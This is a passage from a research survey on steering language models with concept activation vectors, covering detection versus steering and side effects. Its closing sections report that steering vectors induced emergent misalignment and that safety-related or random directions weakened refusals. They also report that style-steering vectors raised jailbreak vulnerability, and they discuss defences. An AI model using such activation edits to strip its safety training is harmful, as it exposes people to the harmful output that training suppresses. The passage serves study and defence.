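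The experiments tested 13 values of λ on three models from different developers, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Because a longer step usually has a larger effect, they compared all directions at step lengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

The direction that best detected a concept was never the best one for steering the model. Detection peaked at an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 and fell to 0.60 to 0.89 with the difference of means, while steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference of means.

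The direction that best detected sentiment steered the models about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 per cent more effective. Most of that advantage seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used for detection and those used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

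Steering with the difference of means can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A classifier perfectly separated the two kinds of question using the model's activations. But when they added the difference of means, the model made up more answers instead of replying that the place doesn't exist. They think the direction had captured differences in how the questions were worded. They also tried a direction taken from the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", which reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent.

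For output format, by contrast, a single direction detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code formatting, and adding that direction removed the formatting every time. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't predict which concepts can be steered, so the only way to find out seems to be to push the model along the direction and look at the output.

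### The effect depends on the text

Even a good direction works in some places and not in others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this with a sensitivity much like TCAV's. Instead of a class logit, they use the total probability q of next tokens that express the concept. For positive sentiment these might be "wonderful", "great" and so on. The rate at which q changes along v is

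$$\frac{dq}{d\epsilon}=\sigma(u)\;\sigma(r)\;\operatorname{corr}(r,u)$$

Here u lists how fast each token's logit changes along v, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the logits overall. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the concept's words, so it is small when q is near 0 or 1. The third, alignment, is whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's words.

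Suppose a step raises the logits of all the positive words at a rate of 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. After "The film was", the positive words might have a total probability q of 0.1. Capacity and responsiveness are then both 0.3 and alignment is 1, so q rises at a rate of 0.09. After "The capital of France is", q might be 0.001, and the same change in the logits raises it at a rate of 0.001.

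Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models, using 16,000 passages of web text. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. With low alignment, a step could make the concept less likely. Some pattern like this follows from the formula for tiny steps, but it also held for steps of the size people use for steering, which is the more useful finding.

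In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept, computed separately in two contexts, had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A single CAV is therefore a compromise between many local directions, and the average effect of steering may hide contexts in which it backfires.

Capacity also helps explain why probes are weak at steering. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand dimensions, and difference-of-means CAVs had 26 per cent more capacity than probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, the median steering score rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The improved probes often did about as well as the difference of means, so subtracting two averages already gave most of the benefit.

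### Side effects

The most common side effect is a loss of quality. With every steering method that Wu and colleagues used, a longer step made the model follow the user's request less well. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Larger changes to the text mostly appeared when the steering was strong enough to damage fluency. A CAV is better at changing which plausible word the model chooses than at introducing unexpected words.

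This may be why steering rarely supplies missing facts. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a probe's direction for hallucination corrected no wrong answers in any of 42 combinations of model and strength. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the steering changed only one position in one layer, so a better procedure might do more.

Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a humbler aim: making models say "I don't know". They steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this turned 44 per cent of the uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, but only 5 per cent of the confident ones. The model also lost 7 per cent of its correct answers. Steering only when a probe flagged the question reduced that loss to 2 per cent and kept about two thirds of the benefit. The reduction was smaller in the other two models, partly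 because they had lost fewer correct answers to begin with.

Pushing a model along one concept's direction can also move it along another's. In the activations that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues examined, sentiment and depression shared more directions than either shared with political leaning. They calculate from the geometry that removing the main directions for either sentiment or depression would remove roughly 22 to 33 per cent of the other, measured by squared length. The change in the model's replies could be larger or smaller.

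Earlier work found that models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that steering can have the same effect. A vector derived from such training made an otherwise unchanged model give coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, although it almost never did so without steering. The effect grew with the strength of steering, then declined as the text became incoherent.

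These vectors summarise everything that changed during a round of training, unlike CAVs, which are made from examples of a concept. The finding shows that a direction from a narrow source can have broad effects, but not that a sentiment CAV will have them. Cao and colleagues also cite a study in which the effects of steering were mostly limited to one subject.

They also cite work closer to ordinary use. In one case, vectors meant to reduce unnecessary refusals or enforce an output format made models more vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safety training. A developer who steers a model for style should therefore repeat its safety tests with the steering on.

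### Refusals and safety training

Researchers with access to a model's internals have also used safety-related CAVs to weaken its refusals. This suggests that safety training leaves intact much of the model's ability to write harmful text and adds a tendency to refuse that may depend on a small part of the activations. Galeone and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single difference-of-means direction separated harmful from harmless requests and also controlled refusal.

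Random directions can also weaken refusals, according to research that Cao and colleagues describe, so this effect alone doesn't show that safety is stored in one direction. Some of the effect may come from disturbing the activations at all, in which case refusal is fragile whichever way the activations are pushed. As with TCAV scores, the effect of a safety-related CAV means little without a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

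There is less evidence on defences. Wu and colleagues mention two training methods that make models more robust to attack. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Circuit breakers teach it to divert activations that would lead to harmful output. The benchmark didn't test either defence, and resistance to hostile prompts wouldn't show that refusals survive direct changes to the activations. Even if refusals did survive, anyone with the model's weights could still retrain it.
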